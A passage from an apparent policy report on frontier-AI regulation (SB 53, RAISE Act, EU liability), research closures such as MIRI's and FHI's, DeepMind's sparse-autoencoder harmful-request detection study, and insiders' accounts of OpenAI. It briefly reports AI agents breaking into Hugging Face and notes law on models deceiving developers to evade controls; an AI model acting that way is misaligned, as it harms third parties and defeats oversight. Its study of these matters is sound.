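| Harm it addresses | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety document | Detailed protocol the developer must follow | Published framework the developer must follow |
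| Limit on release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | None |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Report on each model | Compliance statement within 30 days of release | Public report by the day of release |
| Internal use | Same safety test as for release | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
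| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job is managing the most serious risks |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers and be able to cut them off | None |
| Penalties | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
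| State body | Board of Frontier Models | No new board; existing agencies receive reports and advise |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

SB 53 turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. A large developer must publish its safety report by the time it releases a model, which rules out a delay like Google's three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It must not make materially misleading statements about its safety framework. It can still drop a promise from the framework, but if the change is important, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

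However, each company writes its own framework, and the law does not specify how much risk is too much. A developer with a lax framework can comply by doing the little it requires. The penalties are also small for companies this large. A one-million-dollar penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that must publish a framework, although the attorney general can seek it for each violation.

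Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 itself became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell (2025) also found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections. An engineer who finds a danger outside her own job may still have rights under California's general whistleblower law, but she does not get all the protections in SB 53.

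The veto message may not fully explain Newsom's decision. He had criticised the bill's coverage, but SB 53 has much the same coverage. Legislators instead removed the audits, the shutdown requirement and the larger penalties, none of which he had specifically objected to. Opposition from companies and members of Congress would explain these changes, as would the working group's advice, which favoured transparency and checking over strict liability. Both probably contributed, but the public record does not show which mattered more to Newsom.

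### An incident SB 53 missed

California officials said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho. Most of the law's reporting categories apply only after someone has died or been hurt, or after a catastrophic risk has caused harm. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

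SB 1047 had a broader definition. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of a model's controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company did not make a mass-casualty event more likely, but it would have had a harder case to make. If it had lost, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen around 8 July, three days after it began treating the matter as a security incident. Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake for this reason.

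California may not have lost much safety in this case, because OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. Mandatory reporting matters more for incidents a company would rather keep secret, and outsiders cannot know how many of those there are.

### Did the veto help or delay the law?

The veto arguably helped. It led to an expert report that Newsom had commissioned himself and could not easily ignore, and to a law, SB 53, that more of the industry could accept. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

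But SB 1047 had already passed both chambers and needed only a signature. The gentler SB 53 received 29 Senate votes, one fewer than SB 1047. So SB 53 should be compared with SB 1047 as if it had become law. SB 1047's first duties would have applied from January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect, though its audits and main penalties would not have started until 2026. The veto therefore delayed the requirement for safety documents by one year, and it has so far prevented the audits, the shutdown requirement and the limit on release.

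New York's experience suggests that companies could have weakened a stricter law before the audits began, either by challenging it in court or by lobbying.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 does, with the same two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53.

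MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act now covers the same models and companies as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, the same as in California. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also gave its Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, broad power to write further rules, which California did not do. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

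SB 53 has been a blueprint for other states, as Newsom hoped. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. But following SB 53 left New York with a weaker law than the one its legislature had first passed. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Hochul could have aligned New York with a stricter model, or she might have objected to both.

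### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Governor Newsom of California responded the same day with *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025).

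An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal statute that overrides it. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, but it did not spare California from the order. This weakens the argument that signing SB 1047 would have provoked a federal attack that the milder law avoided.

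Congress considered at least two drafts in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stronger bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Like the House draft, it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulties but still thought it was the most likely route to action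 that year.

Pre-emption would therefore not always weaken the rules. The Senate draft is closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is, because it would let the government stop a release. A federal law that removed the state rules and put little in their place would weaken regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but it remained in force in November 2026.

### Newsom returns to the vetoed ideas

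On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting report appeared two months later and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

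Some of this goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down a model but gave officials no general emergency power to order a shutdown. Newsom had asked for evidence in 2024, and he could say that he acted when it arrived. But he had also agreed in his veto message that the state should act before serious harm occurred, and part of the evidence was break-ins by AI agents.

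For now these are recommendations. Newsom also signed two laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the decision will fall to the legislature and his successor.

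### The EU's directive and an injured patient

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, dealt with legal claims by people hurt by AI systems. A directive is an EU law that each member country must write into its own law. In most EU countries, a person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. The directive would have given claimants a right to ask a court for evidence and a presumption about causation.

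In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system that automatically decides the order in which emergency patients are seen. It puts Anna, a young woman having a stroke, near the end of the queue, and she suffers permanent brain damage while she waits. She suspects that the developer trained the system on data from too few young stroke patients, which would breach its duty under the EU's AI Act to use suitable data.

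Anna first asks the developer for its records on the training data. If it refuses, she can go to court, where she has to show that her claim is plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose whatever is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer disobeys, the court presumes that it breached the duty unless the developer proves otherwise.

Suppose the records show that the data was unsuitable. Anna would normally still have to prove that the bad data caused her low place in the queue, which even the developer's engineers might struggle to work out. Under the directive, the court would presume this link if it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's decision. The developer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a version of the system trained on better data, which ranked patients like Anna correctly,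 still put her last. It could also avoid the presumption by showing that Anna had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The presumption would not cover the link between the long wait and the brain damage, which Anna would still have to prove.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to propose something else. An EU law of this kind needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the member countries' governments, and the directive faced opposition in both. Kosma Złotowski, who was preparing the opinion of Parliament's internal market committee, had called the directive premature and unnecessary that January. Several governments doubted that they needed it on top of the AI Act and new rules on defective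 products.

Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the directive as rapporteur, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and blamed industry lobbying. He argued that the Commission was choosing legal uncertainty and a "Wild West" approach that would benefit only the largest technology companies, while smaller European firms would face different liability rules in each country. Voss had only just begun consulting on the proposal, and Parliament had not voted on it, so the Commission withdrew the proposal before finding out whether a compromise was possible.

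The timing also raised suspicions that the Commission had yielded to American pressure. On the day it adopted its programme, the American vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission takes weeks to prepare such a programme, but American officials and companies had been making the same complaint for longer than that. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, denied that it was yielding to American pressure and told the Financial Times that it wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape. She later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules anyway, since each country would have implemented it differently.

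Virkkunen's explanation partly supports Voss. The lack of agreement was real, but if the Commission wanted fewer rules, it was also a convenient reason to withdraw the directive. Voss had an interest in defending a proposal he was in charge of, but he belongs to the same centre-right party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and gained little by accusing her Commission of helping big technology companies. None of this shows that lobbyists decided the matter, and the official and political reasons are hard to separate because lobbying could have caused some of the disagreement the Commission cited.

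Virkkunen's point about uniformity is a fair criticism of the proposal, but it is a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every member country, than for having no law. A 2024 study for Parliament by the law professor Philipp Hacker had recommended a regulation, with the scope widened to cover software in general.

### How much the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

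For Anna, the new directive is in some ways better than the one the Commission withdrew. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and she can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. She must show that the system was defective and that the defect injured her. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it does not comply. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided Anna shows they are likely.

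The directive does not help her if the system worked properly and the hospital misused it, for instance by ignoring the instructions. It covers only claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against the hospital falls under ordinary national law. It also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A man whom an AI system rejected for a job because of his ethnicity could not use it, and neither could a small business that lost money. The withdrawn directive would have helped both of them obtain evidence and prove causation wherever national law gave them a claim based on fault.

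The Commission presented the two directives on the same day in 2022 as complementary measures. The EU adopted the one on products four months before the Commission abandoned the other, so the substitute was not a response to the withdrawn proposal's failure. SB 53, by contrast, was a second attempt by the same senator at much the same problem.

Procedure helps explain the difference. Wiener could put a new bill before California's legislature within months of the veto, and Newsom had publicly committed to finding another approach. Voss could not do the same, because only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws. Parliament can ask it for a new proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives its reasons.

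## Research groups and programmes that closed or changed course

The European Commission withdrew its own proposal and gave its reason in a few words. Only a few researchers who end their own work publish a post-mortem, which explains more fully why they stopped and what they learned. They know the project first-hand, but they can still be wrong about why it ended. For example, a founder who lost a customer and a co-founder in the same year may not know which loss ended the project.

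### MIRI's mathematics of idealised agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has changed course several times, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). Its founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

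From 2013 MIRI's main research programme was Agent Foundations. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. Simple theories put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI system is part of the world, much smaller than it, and may have to reason about itself. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that the aim was to clear up basic confusions so that future developers could see the problem properly. He did not expect the mathematics to lead directly to a method for building a safe system. He cited Yudkowsky's comparison with people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus.

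One of the programme's best-known results is logical induction, a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. For example, someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi might give each digit from 0 to 9 a one-in-ten chance. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a reasoner to know everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Logical induction treats probabilities like prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. Soares called the result an interesting hint about how AI systems might reason, not a full answer.

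Progress of this kind is hard to measure. Soares admitted that people would have to judge it mostly from abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations.

### The research that "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme, in which researchers wrote software to test their ideas. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's models through many small adjustments, because they thought systems trained that way would be too opaque to align. MIRI kept the technical details private. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the people involved "expect this research to die soon".

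Two years later he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They thought it was moving too slowly for a field working to a deadline. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its work, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

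Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Mann and colleagues faced a similar question about their medical trial, but they could check how much of the planned care each patient had received. Outsiders have no such records for MIRI's project. The statement is good evidence that MIRI's leaders had lost hope, since they had little reason to invent an embarrassing admission. But a researcher with a similar idea today could not learn from it which mistake to avoid.

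Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI also continued some theoretical work, which it published. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as depending on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

### From research to campaigning

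In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon explained in a post that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful about governments. GPT-4 was more capable than some of his colleagues had expected, and when MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Meanwhile, an article by Yudkowsky calling for a moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. MIRI's research manager disagreed in a note to Bourgon's post, arguing that technical research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term and that officials lacked well-grounded technical arguments more than they lacked public campaigns.

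In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team. MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from it in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as a separate group. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

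Demski and MIRI both linked the closure to the change of strategy. MIRI's leaders closed the team because they expected further results to come too late, a forecast that could be wrong even if they understood the research well. They did not conclude that the mathematics was wrong. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Money is an unlikely explanation, because MIRI's yearly spending stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2024.

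MIRI gave up this research even though it was campaigning for a halt that would give researchers more time. Bourgon's post partly explains this by saying that Soares and Yudkowsky think people are not yet capable enough to solve alignment and should use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Anyone who rejects that view has less reason to think MIRI was right to close the team.

MIRI has since had some success as a campaigner. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Its winter 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. It then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, according to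 MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts show that donors like the new plan, but they don't help explain what went wrong with the old one.

### Two small ventures

Søren Elverlin's start-up AISafety.com tried to combine alignment research with a business. According to *Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023), his team of four planned to use GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to automate office work for companies and get research data in return. Elverlin suspected that language models were generally weak at strategic reasoning, which would affect estimates of when they would become dangerous. For example, if a customer wanted a delivery slightly sooner than a company's normal procedure allowed, an employee might bend the procedure to win a valuable order, but the team could not get GPT-3 to do so.

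Elverlin put in $55,000 of his own money, took no salary and received a $50,000 grant. At the start he gave the company a 20 percent chance of success. He found one client, which paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project that did not provide the data he wanted. He stopped in April 2023, after 18 months. The client was about to choose a competing in-house system, and Microsoft was planning to add language models to Office. Experiments with GPT-4 also suggested that the failures he was studying came from GPT-3's limited ability rather than a lasting weakness in strategic reasoning.

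The GPT-4 experiments are the most informative part of Elverlin's account because they tested his theory on a better model and disproved it. He also admitted that winning customers was probably his weak point. He had kept the company quiet to avoid speeding up AI development, which made it harder to find clients and investors. A better salesperson might have kept the client but would still have had unpromising data. AISafety.com is now a directory of resources for people interested in AI safety, run mostly by volunteers on about $100,000 a year.

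Coordinal Research, which lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, was building a system to run safety experiments on request. A researcher could ask it to repeat a published result with some change, and it would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of what it had done. The founder raised $125,000 from an investor and parted with two co-founders within about four months.

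In early 2026 the founder spent about $30,000 on compute in a month to test the system on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks. With outliers removed, its average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, on a scale where 1 matches METR's reference solutions. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. The founder was exhausted and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. In April Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience.

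The founder's frank post-mortem lists many causes, including constant fundraising, a job that was really three jobs, and AI companies releasing products that did what Coordinal's tools did. Any of these might have been enough to end the project, so we can't tell from the list which one did. The point about AI companies has the best support, because the products exist and newer models already match or beat Coordinal's scores. It also means that Coordinal's success might have made little difference, since safety researchers would soon have had similar tools anyway.

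Other lessons are closer to guesses. The founder thinks that running the benchmark six to ten months earlier would have made funding much easier to attract. That may be true, but Coefficient Giving's objection was about research experience, and a good score might not have answered it. The founder also suspects that small grants can do harm by keeping a project going without paying for the work itself. Coordinal's $125,000 would not have covered compute, contractors and two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Elverlin's company had even less money, which fits the suspicion. But two failures cannot show how many small projects succeeded on similar sums.

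### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. It studied threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects, including AI, and had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024; its members did not choose to stop.

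Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), blamed its closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI won a £13.3 million grant in 2018. The donation behind it was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, but much of the money remained unspent because the institute could not hire. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Getting a small, already approved grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, an amount of work that one administrator named "the Oxford".

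Oxford said much less. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes another statement, in which the university calls the decision "difficult" and thanks the researchers for an important contribution. Neither statement gives a reason, and Oxford could have made them whether it was short of administrators, embarrassed by the institute or tired of arguing with it.

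In early 2023 Bostrom apologised for racist comments in an email he had written in 1996, and the institute faced a backlash. The scandal cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which had begun about three years before, but embarrassment over it may have influenced the later decision on contracts.

Sandberg's report is more useful than Oxford's statements, partly because he criticises his own institute. He wrote that FHI had put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and somewhat failed to adapt its informal structure as it grew. He also warned that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete. But he does not establish why the faculty acted. He mentions its limited capacity to handle hiring, which suggests overwork, while the misunderstandings suggest a bad relationship. Extra administrators might have saved FHI if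 the faculty was only overworked, but not if it no longer wanted the institute. The faculty's own records might show which was true.

FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became GovAI, the organisation for which Williams and Freund later assessed Anthropic's policy. GovAI's survival suggests that FHI's problem was its place in the university rather than its subject, although the team may also have survived because it was unusually strong.

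### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, decided to put less effort into a tool called the sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

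activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many patterns at once, so almost all the strengths are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers do not specify the patterns in advance. They hoped that each pattern would correspond to a concept the model uses, such as violence or danger, so that they could see what the model was representing and perhaps notice if it was deceiving them.

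There is no list of a model's true concepts to check the patterns against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the tool on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to one of Google's Gemma models. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. The test included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a harmful request.

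The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = constant + weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + …

Training chooses weights that give harmful requests high scores. The probe could use every activation, while the autoencoder detectors used between one and 50 patterns. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do well on familiar examples and the autoencoder detectors to do better on new ones. A detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data.

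The probe detected harmful requests in new examples better than the detectors built from autoencoder patterns did. Each detector was scored on the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on new ones. A detector using a single autoencoder pattern could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 patterns was nearly perfect on familiar examples but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap with the probe.

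Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score on new examples fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the chat-trained version. They could not rule out other causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned accidental features as readily as meaningful ones.

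The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of its patterns responded to question marks and revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by spotting questions. The researchers removed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

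Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, for example when using them to remove knowledge from models. Taking all the results together, the team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a "game-changer". They kept them for exploratory work and moved on to other projects, including the study of models deliberately made to deceive.

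### Replies and later results

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, agreed that many people had hoped for too much. He thought those who wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents should change their minds. He had always treated the tool as a rough way of grouping activations, and he still expected rough understanding to be useful where nobody has the labelled examples a probe needs. His own example was removing gender bias from a classifier without data that isolated gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting words had also worked well there, which made him less confident.

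Another reader objected that the test favoured the probe by starting from a human definition of harm. The model might use a slightly different concept, and the autoencoder could have lost points even if it had found that concept correctly. The reader suggested testing whether the autoencoder could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request. This objection is good if the purpose is to understand the model, but it matters much less to a company that wants to catch harmful requests and can do so with a probe that needs little compute.

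Anthropic researchers had found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried them on a wide variety of datasets and found that they only occasionally beat simpler methods. Other methods could also match their success at finding flaws in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team admitted that promising results had repeatedly fooled them until they tried harder to find a strong alternative, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Two of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is not fully independent of it.

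A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), has since tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but this is more direct evidence that sparse autoencoders miss much of what they are supposed to find, because the probe experiments left open whether harmful intent was just a bad concept to look for.

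### Why a negative result can teach more than a closure

The DeepMind study compared the probe and the autoencoder on the same model and the same requests, so readers can see how each method performed under the same conditions. Closures don't allow this kind of comparison, because nobody can rerun an organisation such as Coordinal with one founder, an earlier benchmark and no app.

Critics could also object to particular steps of the study and propose better ones. The models and the original autoencoders are public, but one of the datasets is internal to Google, so outsiders can run a similar test but not repeat it exactly. If DeepMind had moved its researchers to other projects without publishing, outsiders could have read the change as a budget cut, a loss of interest in safety or a verdict on the tool.

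The experiment shows that a linear probe did better on one task with one family of models, but not that the DeepMind team was right to move on. That also depended on what else its members could have worked on and how much they thought future autoencoders would improve. Smith and colleagues said they found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Soares had the same difficulty in 2020, but other researchers can keep working on the DeepMind team's question because they know what the team tried.

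## What departing insiders say and what their employers say

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published enough about its test for outsiders to challenge it. By contrast, when a company closes a team or dismisses staff, outsiders usually have only the accounts of the people who left and their employer. Neither side has to publish the records needed to check those accounts.

### Sorting the claims

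Departing insiders and their employers can each be right about some things and wrong about others, so it helps to judge their claims one by one.

Departing insiders and their employers agree on some claims. These are usually safe to rely on, because opponents seldom agree on something false that hurts one of them. They dispute other claims that a budget, a contract or a dated email would settle. For these, it matters who holds the document and whether anyone independent has seen it.

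Claims about motive are harder to settle. People often act for several reasons at once and may not know which mattered most, so a single document is rarely enough. The best evidence is usually how the same employer treated other people who did the same thing.

The table sorts the earlier cases this way. It leaves out the two start-ups and the DeepMind study, where the people doing the work were the ones who decided to stop.

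| Case | Both sides accept | Documents that could settle a dispute | Dispute over motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google closed it before it met | Google's internal messages from that week | Did Google want advice or good publicity? |
| Axon's board | The board had not reviewed the school drone when Smith announced it | Axon's lab records on face recognition since 2019 | Was Smith exploiting a tragedy or joining a debate? |
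| OpenAI's board | The directors dismissed Altman without hearing his side | The full WilmerHale report | Did Altman mean to mislead them? |
| Superalignment | OpenAI closed the team when its leaders left | Compute requests and the decisions on them | Were chips scarce, or was safety a low priority? |
| AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment | OpenAI moved staff to other teams | Job descriptions before and after | Routine reorganisation or loss of interest? |
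| Preparedness | People in existing teams now lead the work | Staff time and budgets before and after the change | Better integration or weaker oversight? |
| White House commitments | No company has formally cancelled them | Security audits and compliance records | Did companies act to keep a promise or for business reasons? |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic dropped its general promise | What managers told staff and recruits about the promise | Competition, money or approaching thresholds? |
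| SB 1047 | The next law covered much the same models | Drafts of the veto message and records of lobbying | Principle or pressure? |
| AI Liability Directive | The Commission withdrew it before Parliament voted | The Commission's letters to and from governments and companies | Deadlock or a wish for fewer rules? |
| MIRI's Agent Foundations team | MIRI's leaders expected results too late | Notes on the alternatives they considered | No public dispute |
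| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford decided to close it | The faculty's records | Overwork, or a wish to be rid of the institute? |

Nearly all of these documents belong to the organisations whose conduct is in question. An organisation's refusal to release them is only slight evidence against it, because most organisations keep personnel and budget records private out of habit, even flattering ones. A refusal is stronger evidence if the organisation has already published a summary of the same document, as OpenAI did with WilmerHale's findings.

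### Why each side tells the story as it does

Insiders see some things directly and have to guess at others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in the company. In an interview with Fortune (2024) that August, he described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what they could publish. His job let him observe this. He could only guess at the motives of others who had resigned, and he said he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

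In the same interview, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Two months later, Fortune no longer presented this as an estimate, writing that it "had become clear" that around half the safety staff had gone. The estimate may well be right, and OpenAI's staff lists would settle the question, but both articles rely on the same former employee.

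People who leave may also have grievances, shares in the old company or, like Leike, a job at a competitor. Shares can discourage criticism, since a critic who still owns them loses money if the criticism hurts the company. Journalists may have connections too. When Platformer first reported that OpenAI had ended its Mission Alignment team, the reporter disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic. That connection hardly matters here, because OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

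Companies know more but have more reasons to keep quiet. They owe former staff confidentiality, and anything they say may be used against them in court or alarm investors. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and had served it with a subpoena shortly after it confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A company in that position would probably issue a vague statement about any dismissal, whether it had behaved well or badly. A specific statement that the other side could disprove deserves more weight, whoever makes it.

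### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The Decoder put the potential loss at millions of dollars.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the terms on 17 May 2024, the same day Leike published his criticism. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to give up equity that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal is evidence that his criticism is sincere, because few people would give up so much to keep the right to say something they did not believe.

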